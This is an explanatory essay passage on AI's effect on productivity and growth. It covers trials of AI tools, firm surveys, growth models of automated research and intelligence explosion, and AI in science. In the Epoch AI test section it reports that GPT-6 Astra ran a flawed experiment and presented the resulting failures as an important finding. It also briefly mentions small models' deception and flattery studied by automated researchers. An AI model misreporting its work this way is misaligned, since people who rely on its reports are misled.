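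The effect on measured productivity depends on how many hours the work takes. If producing that $4 billion of output takes the average number of hours for its value, GDP grows and output per hour stays the same. If it takes fewer hours, perhaps because highly paid engineers do most of the work, national output per hour rises even if the people who use AI are no more productive.

Once the data centre is running, its owner sells AI services. VoxEU reports that AI's contribution is already visible in the value added of industries such as data processing and computer systems design. An industry's value added is its output minus what it buys from other businesses. If a law firm pays $10,000 for AI and produces the same legal work as before, the supplier's value added rises by roughly $10,000 and the law firm's falls by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. GDP grows only if the firm produces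 more, or if it needs fewer people and they find other work. The column therefore predicts that the largest effects will come from productivity gains and reorganisation.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) describes two scenarios. If AI spreads across many industries, it raises what the economy can produce for years. If it stays with the big cloud companies and specialised providers, returns level off and the economy is vulnerable once the investment boom ends. Company surveys suggest that many firms are experimenting with AI but fewer use it on a large scale.

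### How much productivity growth would pay for AI?

*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* (Martens, 2024), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, compares the cost of AI with what it might add to the economy. The first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, cost about $1,000 to train in 2017. By late 2024, the leading models cost nearly $200 million each. The cost of a given amount of computing halved every 2.1 to 2.5 years, but the amount developers used for each model grew more than ten-million-fold.

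Training costs were rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a model would cost about $60 billion to train in 2030 and almost $6 trillion in 2035, and Martens finds the 2035 figure hard to believe. The data centres cost about ten times as much as one training run, but a company can use them to train several models and then to serve customers. Martens also relies on an estimate that AI chips lose all their value in 8.5 months because better ones come out so fast. That now looks much too pessimistic, since rents for older chips were rising in 2026.

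Martens estimates that productivity would have to grow 3% a year across the advanced economies to sustain these costs to 2030. US productivity grew 2.4% over the latest year, and Europe's grew far less. Even the optimistic forecast in the paper, a gain of nearly 10% from Goldman Sachs, would not be enough. The paper's summary describes this as 10% a year, but the text compares it with Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Spread over ten years, the gain would add about 1 point a year, raising the pre-pandemic US rate of 1.5% only to 2.5%.

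Spending is still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors can fund losses for years, so this growth doesn't prove Martens wrong.

The 3% threshold is a loose guide, because AI companies' revenue and national productivity can move separately, as with the telecom carriers. For example, an AI company that takes advertising away from a search engine earns money without making anyone more productive. Martens also points out that companies can spread the cost of a large model over many smaller models derived from it, which may have far more users.

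### What experiments with workers found

Field experiments can show what AI does for its users by comparing similar people doing their ordinary jobs with and without it. Some of the best-known results come from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

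Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 software developers. Those who received an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, measured by the number of code changes they submitted. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the number of code changes does not measure how much each was worth.

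A larger trial of ordinary office work had less striking results. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomly chose which of 7,137 employees at 66 companies would get an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. In the second half of the six-month trial, those who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. But the researchers found no change in how much work people did or what kind. The spare time may be very welcome to employees, but it raises their employer's output only if they use it to produce something.

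### METR's developer trials

For its first trial, published in July 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects, which anyone can read and contribute to. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, averaging about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

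Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they often knew exactly what to change. The AI lacked that background. Developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, and they spent time reading and correcting the ones they accepted. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code. The models in the study were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

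METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time and the new ones in 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, because the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

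The estimates are also probably too low. By early 2026, many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that the study design no longer worked well and decided to change it. As AI becomes more useful, it becomes harder to recruit people for a comparison group that works without it.

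Perhaps the most important finding is that the first group overestimated AI's effect on their productivity by about 39 percentage points. This matters because many estimates of AI's benefits come from asking workers how much time they save.

### Can frontier models do Epoch AI's own work?

Epoch AI has tested whether frontier models can replace its own staff on particular tasks. In an early version, one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to automate his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine at first, but had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would have preferred to start from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. In another task, ChatGPT's web browser, Atlas, got stuck on the footnotes while moving a finished article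 from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and newsletter.

The institute later turned this into a larger test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks taken from regular work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Six models attempted the tasks, and graders judged the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

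A score of 65% does not mean AI can save 65% of the time these tasks take, because the models may have met mainly the easy requirements and some of their mistakes would ruin the whole task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who used that report without checking it would have been worse off than with no report. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

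Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, although the two in the title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

All the tasks come from one small research institute, so the scores may not apply to other offices. The pass mark is also very strict. A draft that fails can still save time if a person can fix it quickly, and the test doesn't measure how long that takes. But the test helps to explain how benchmark scores can rise for years with little effect on employment or output. Even when a model is just below the standard, a person still has to read everything it produces, and the employer can hand over the task once the model passes. This had already happened with basic charts, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because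 Fable 5.1 usually got them right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates making them.

Results on freelance work are similar, with faster recent progress. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that tests like this one and GDPval use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

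### Where the saved time goes

Much of the time saved on a task may never become extra output for a company. Imagine an office where everyone works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing reports. Half of the staff use AI, which makes their writing 30% faster, but they need an hour a week to check and correct what it writes. Half of the time they save goes into useful work, and the rest is lost to longer breaks or waiting for a manager's approval.

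| | Hours saved per person per week | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Faster writing | 3.0 | 7.5% |
| After checking and corrections | 2.0 | 5.0% |
| Averaged over all staff | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Used to produce something | 0.5 | 1.25% |

The numbers are invented, but each loss also happens in practice. METR's developers and Epoch AI's staff both had to check and fix what AI produced. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 50% of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day.

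Waiting matters because most work passes through several people. Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, examined data on about 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes into their products, but reviewing a change took 91% longer. At the company level, Faros AI found no clear link between AI use and performance. Faros AI isn't a neutral source, and teams that choose AI may differ in other ways. Still, one would expect this pattern when only one stage of a process gets faster.

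Demand can also stay the same. A company with 1,000 employees needs 1,000 payslips a month, however quickly its payroll department can produce them. The department's productivity rises only if the company cuts the department's hours or gives the staff other work. Managers may cut hours only as people leave, which can take years. Until then, official statistics count the full working day.

Denmark has unusually good data on what happens after workers save time, because researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should help. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, much less than in most experiments, and there was no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours. Chatbots also created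 new tasks for some workers, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, looking out for homework written by ChatGPT. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks.

### What companies report

Even the number of companies using AI is uncertain. Baily and colleagues compare a US Census Bureau survey, in which about 17% of firms used AI in March 2026, with a McKinsey survey from a few months earlier, in which 88% did. The Census Bureau's sample represents all American firms, most of which are small, while McKinsey's contains many large corporations. Large firms employ a lot of people, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI must be well above 17%.

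Few executives had noticed a gain by early 2026. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. That would be a modest gain, although executives may be no better at forecasting than METR's developers were.

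Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect using company accounts. From data on more than 12,000 European firms, they estimated that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%. Because firms that adopt AI are often better run to begin with, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar US firms, which shouldn't depend on how good the European firm's managers are. Medium-sized and large firms accounted for most of the gain, and those that also spent more on training and software gained more. However, an industry that was doing well in both Europe and the US for another reason could produce the same result.

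These findings conflict less than they seem to. A 4% gain spread over several years is about 1% a year, which an executive could easily miss because sales, prices and staff numbers often change by more than that.

### How much of the acceleration is AI?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, November 2025) made one of the most direct attempts to measure this. They asked a large sample of Americans how much time generative AI saved them at work. The average across all workers, including those who never used it, was 1.6% of working hours. Using this figure in a standard model of the economy, they estimated that AI had raised output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out. Over about the same period, output per hour rose 1.9 percentage points more than its 2015–19 trend implied, so AI could explain as much as two-thirds of the difference. Industries where workers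 reported larger time savings also tended to have faster productivity growth compared with their own past.

The 1.3% is best read as an upper limit. It is based on the assumptions that people report their time savings accurately, which METR's developers did not, and that they turn all the saved time into output, which the Danish data and the trial at 66 companies give reason to doubt. It works out to about half a percentage point a year. The contribution could have grown since then, because both the models and their use have advanced a lot.

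Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025. He suggested that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve, where earlier investment in reorganising work starts to raise productivity. He relied partly on a forecast of 3.7% GDP growth in the last quarter of the year, but the first official estimate, published a few days later, was 1.4%. The lower figure reduces his estimate of productivity growth but doesn't mean his explanation is wrong.

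The timing makes it hard to attribute faster productivity growth mainly to AI. Since ChatGPT's release, output per hour has grown about 0.7 points a year faster than its pre-pandemic trend, according to the St. Louis figures. But over the whole period since late 2019, which includes the years before chatbots, it has grown 0.8 points faster than in the previous cycle. Something else must have raised productivity at first, and it may still be doing so.

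One possible explanation for the productivity gains is the pandemic, which pushed businesses to adopt remote work and online sales and led many people to change jobs or start companies. Another is weak hiring. Many firms had taken on more people than they needed in 2021 and 2022, so they could later expand without adding staff. Gains from weak hiring end once existing staff are fully occupied.

The AI boom could also raise average productivity through the companies that supply AI. Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that the productivity gains of the time came from making computers, not using them, and the same could be true of data centres and AI services today. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for corporations outside finance may be a sign of this. Their output per hour rose 5.0% over the latest year, and their profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Large profits at a few technology companies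 could help explain both numbers, but the published totals don't show which companies earned the money.

Baily and colleagues don't credit AI with any particular part of recent productivity growth, but they expect it to bring a noteworthy gain. They reason that generative AI resembles earlier technologies that raised productivity for decades, because it is spreading widely, keeps improving, and has already led to other inventions such as coding agents. They are very uncertain about the size and timing of the gain. Most firms still have to reorganise, and companies could be left with idle data centres if demand disappoints.

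They also give a reason why AI's contribution is hard to see. Earlier digital technology, including older forms of machine learning, has contributed to productivity growth for years, and its effect may now be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace that contribution just to keep growth where it was. Generative AI could already be adding half a percentage point a year while total growth stays close to its long-run average of 2.2%.

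## Could AI speed up growth in a way that computers did not?

Computers raised US productivity growth for about nine years, and then it fell back. AI could do more, for two reasons. It can take over many kinds of office work, whereas older software mostly handled tasks that a programmer could spell out step by step. It can also do research, and a discovery can raise productivity in every industry that uses it. Still, a lasting acceleration would be new. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI in Science* that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for the last 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers did not change that rate for long.

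### AI as extra workers

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* treats AI as extra workers joining the US labour force, which has about 160 million people. It uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of 0.6, if buildings and machines stay the same. Adding 10 million AI workers raises output by about 4%, and adding 50 million raises it by 18%. Doubling the workforce raises output by only about 50%, because twice as many workers have to share the same equipment.

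This limit would disappear if AI and robots could do all the work, including building more equipment. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe such an economy with the equation

output = A × K,

where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each machine produces. Suppose machines produce 40% of their own value each year, people invest a fifth of that in new machines, and 5% of the old ones wear out. The stock then grows 3% a year (8% minus 5%). If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows 11% a year. Steady technical progress would therefore make growth faster and faster.

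Trammell and Korinek review the literature on this question and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, but that automating research alone might not. This makes fast growth soon less likely, because AI in 2026 is much closer to doing research than to running farms, factories and hospitals without people.

### How research turns into growth

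Economists describe the link between research and productivity with an equation for producing ideas:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is now the productivity that comes from everything people have discovered, and S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling A makes the next 1% improvement eight times as hard (2³).

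Growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which requires

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort growing 4% a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. If effort stopped growing, productivity growth would gradually slow, reaching 0.4% a year after 50 years.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much harder ideas have become to find. Their best-known example is Moore's law. By 2014, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

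Chips were one of the easiest fields to improve, even though people often cite that figure to show how badly research productivity has fallen. Research effort grew about 7% a year and chip density grew about 35% a year, so β was only about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. Doubling research effort therefore produced about five doublings of chip density but only a third of a doubling in overall productivity.

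The equation also shows why a large one-time increase in research wouldn't speed up growth permanently. If AI made research effort ten times larger overnight, and effort then went back to growing 4% a year, economic growth would eventually return to its earlier rate.

| Years after the increase | Productivity growth per year | Productivity compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | the same |
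| 5 | 5.1% | 38% higher |
| 10 | 3.4% | 58% higher |
| 20 | 2.2% | 81% higher |
| 50 | 1.5% | 106% higher |

Productivity ends up a bit more than twice as high as it would have been, but growth returns to 1.3% a year. The table assumes that nothing slows the use of new discoveries, so the early growth rates are far too high to be realistic. For growth to stay high, research effort has to keep growing faster than it used to.

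### Research that pays for more research

AI could speed up growth in a way that computers did not, because better AI can do more research, including research on AI. Previous technologies had feedback loops too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. But people still did most of the design work. If AI does a growing share of it, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

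A model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, presented makes this precise. The amount of AI labour is

software quality × number of chips × speed of each chip.

If a better algorithm halves the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this speeds up progress depends on r (λ ÷ β), the number of times a technology doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubles software quality, which more than doubles the number of researchers again. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

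The table uses their estimates of r. The last column is calculated for a technology that does all its own research, assuming λ = 1 and no shortage of anything else.

| Field | r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in the whole economy | 0.32 | 4.4 times as long |
| Chess software (the program Stockfish) | 0.825 | 16% longer |
| Other software | about 1.3 | 15% shorter |
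| Computer chips | 5 | 43% shorter |

If r is 1.3 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within the next six years or so. Economists call this a singularity. No real technology can double forever, so in practice progress would speed up until something else ran out.

The two software estimates lie on either side of 1, so we don't know whether AI software could sustain its own acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that it could at about 50%. The chance rises to about 65% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 80% if AI also helps produce more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they aren't independent of the model, because Davidson works at Forethought and the piece draws on work by two of his co-authors.

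The model also combines the loops. Growth keeps accelerating if

0.5 × a + b + c + 5 × d > 1,

where a is the share of tasks AI has taken over in general research, b in producing goods and services, c in software research and d in hardware research. Fully automating software research brings the total to exactly 1, so almost any automation elsewhere would tip it over. Automating just over 13% of the tasks in all four areas would also be enough.

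That seems far too easy, because the model has no bottlenecks. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough AI can always make up for a shortage of something else. It also describes only where the economy is heading, and the acceleration could take decades to notice. Davidson and colleagues raise the objection that automating farms didn't make growth explode, even though tractors produced more food, which fed more people, who could design better tractors. Their main answer is that returns to research diminish much less in software and hardware than elsewhere. They add that automating farms may have put the economy on such a path after all, since their condition doesn't specify when growth would explode.

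Their later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), does estimate a date. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But people who doubt that growth will explode mostly doubt that automation will spread that fast.

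Computing power is the most likely bottleneck within AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, so ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would each have a tenth of the computing power. But an algorithm twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the chips it has. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and data could run short too.

### Training once and running many copies

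Even if AI does no research, it also has the advantage that a trained model can be copied. A hospital that needs ten surgeons has to find ten people who have each trained for years, while an AI company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI notes that companies commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

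This can give increasing returns to computing, meaning that twice the chips produce more than twice the output. Epoch AI writes output as

output = constant × I × T^c,

where I is the computing used to run the model and T is the computing used to train it. Doubling I doubles output by running twice as many copies. The exponent c measures how much running cost a developer can save by training more. If c is 1, a model with ten times as much training can do the same work with a tenth of the computing per task. Doubling the number of chips lets a company double both I and T, and output then rises fourfold. With c at 0.5, it rises 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's estimates put c near 1, but they are very uncertain.

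The steeply diminishing returns in test scores are consistent with this formula, because output here means the amount of work of a given quality. Extra training makes that work cheaper even if it barely raises the top score.

If AI could also make chips, the effect would reinforce itself. In Epoch AI's simplest model, chips produce more chips, and doubling the stock of chips allows twice as much training. If c is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the stock doubles.

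The trade-off between training and running costs holds only over a limited range, typically a few factors of ten. Even the best-trained model needs at least one arithmetic operation to write a token. Epoch AI's argument can still hold despite this limit, because it needs increasing returns only for some number of doublings. A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out prices. If courts can't hear any more cases, quadrupling the number of legal briefs won't quadruple their total value.

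### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most careful argument for slow acceleration. They call bottlenecks "weak links" and assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, well below the 1 in Davidson and colleagues' model.

Their study of US history partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that a technology able to take over many new tasks could speed up growth. At any given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, and most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their TFP growth between then and 2023.

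The evidence for those numbers is weaker than it looks. No official statistics count automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them were done by machines each year. They call this step "heroic." If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' minimum lead over people in the whole business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

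They then ask how much output would rise if AI did all cognitive work perfectly and without limit. Assuming this work is a third of the economy, they find that output would rise by about 18%, or by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5.

However, this calculation assumes that the people who used to do that work stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gains would be about 80% and 125%. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so gains in the first few years would probably be closer to the earlier, lower estimates. But if a third of the workforce were available, society would eventually find some work for them.

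Jones and Tonetti simulate growth from 2020 with β = 3 in two scenarios. In the first, machines keep improving at their historical rate across American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

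Even the slow scenario is close to explosive. Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback into one number, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. At 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see it. A slightly different estimate of β or of past automation would push the number above 1 but barely change growth over the next few decades. So economists who expect slow growth and AI researchers who expect an explosion can agree about the far future and disagree mainly about how quickly it will arrive.

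The fast scenario looks too fast for the early 2020s. It starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, but US output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019. That doesn't rule out a similar acceleration starting later.

If people must always do some of the essential work, growth can't accelerate forever. Suppose 5% of tasks can never be automated, perhaps caring for confused patients at night or teaching small children. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95% makes output about 3.6 times as large. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

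In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an investor who heard Jones speak accepts much of this but expects AI to take over tasks sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. (The post quotes 13% for the fast scenario in 2040, so the numbers seem to have changed since the March draft.) Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, replies in effect that large gains have to wait until AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. For example, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

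### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were about to explode, some economic statistics should already be changing. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) tests for such changes. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists six of these tests.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It was slowing |
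| Wage growth rises | It was slowing |
| Capital gets cheaper very quickly | It did so only slowly, apart from computers |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly |
| Nearly all income goes to owners of capital | Their share was rising by about 0.5 points a year, so this was about 100 years away |
| Software, computers and other information capital make up most of the capital stock | Their share was rising, but this was more than 100 years away |

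Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and the results of his tests are much the same with newer data. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but only to about its long-run average. Capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to the data that Jones and Tonetti use. At that pace, it would take until around 2120 to reach 80%, roughly the level at which faster growth becomes obvious in Nordhaus's simulations.

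But extending trends in a straight line is a poor way to predict an acceleration. In one of Nordhaus's own simulations, information technology improves 10% a year and substitutes fairly well for labour, and growth takes about 70 years to explode. An economist running these tests in the early decades of that simulation would see only slow changes. The tests also use data from before chatbots existed, when computers could replace people in far fewer tasks.

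The tests are better at ruling out an explosion that has already begun than one that a new kind of AI might start. One participant in the forum discussion similarly counted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but still gave it a meaningful probability.

### Research with AI in 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of what AI can do in research. The results differ greatly between fields, and progress has been fastest in mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error.

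Solving 372 of about 4,000 problems is a success rate of roughly 9%. A low rate matters much less in mathematics than in work that people have to check by hand, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. A lab can therefore let a model fail thousands of times and keep the proofs that pass. The Xena Project found that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with formal proofs.

Most research can't be checked the way a proof can. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that to check a prediction about what a protein does, biologists have to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual labs, told Hall that robots can so far run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

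AI safety research offers a similar contrast within a single field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to stop small models from misbehaving. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But each failure came with a score the agents could try to improve.

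When there was no score, AI did much worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. In a repeat of the test in November, two newer models scored close to 50%, and one scored below it. If AI can't tell which projects are worth doing, people still have to choose them, and that choice becomes a bottleneck.

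The 637 scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported something similar in their work. On average, AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

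The idea equation gives a rough estimate of how much saving seven hours a week could raise productivity. A scientist who saves seven hours of a 40-hour week can do about 21% more research. If every researcher did so, productivity growth would rise from 1.3% to 1.6% a year at first, then gradually return to 1.3%, leaving productivity about 7% higher in the long run than it would otherwise have been. This estimate is probably too high, because extra ideas don't add to growth until someone tests them. Growth would stay higher permanently only if the time saved kept increasing.

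Scientists also use AI most for work that isn't the slowest part of research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists with a special ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had chosen to sign up for the plan, so such a high figure is unsurprising.

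Regulation adds delays that better research can't easily shorten. Suppose a new medicine takes four years to design, seven years to test on patients and one year to approve. If AI cuts the design stage to a few weeks, the medicine arrives after about eight years instead of twelve. A company could test many more medicines at once, but each trial needs patients, doctors and money. AI might also pick candidates that are less likely to fail, which could matter more than the four years saved on design. Regulators would still want, with good reason, to see what happens to patients over several years.

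Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research is enough to speed up growth, because millions of automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems, including robotics. That could be true of problems that more thinking can solve, but it is less convincing for clinical trials, where researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better.

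### Two forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

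Ege Erdil, who worked on the software estimates that Davidson and colleagues use, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two forecasts are about slightly different things, since an AI could match every expert some years before machines do all the work, but they are still far apart.

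Patel and Erdil seem to make different assumptions about whether success in mathematics will carry over to work where checking is slow. Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, and it does have some of the same advantages, since a lab can often measure whether a new training method works. Erdil has argued in earlier essays that progress in AI takes large amounts of computing and data as well as clever researchers, so more researchers alone wouldn't speed it up nearly as much.

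Neither is forecasting productivity. If Patel is right about 2030, nurses, builders and electricians will still do much of their work by hand that year, and output per hour will depend on how quickly robots and new ways of working reach them.
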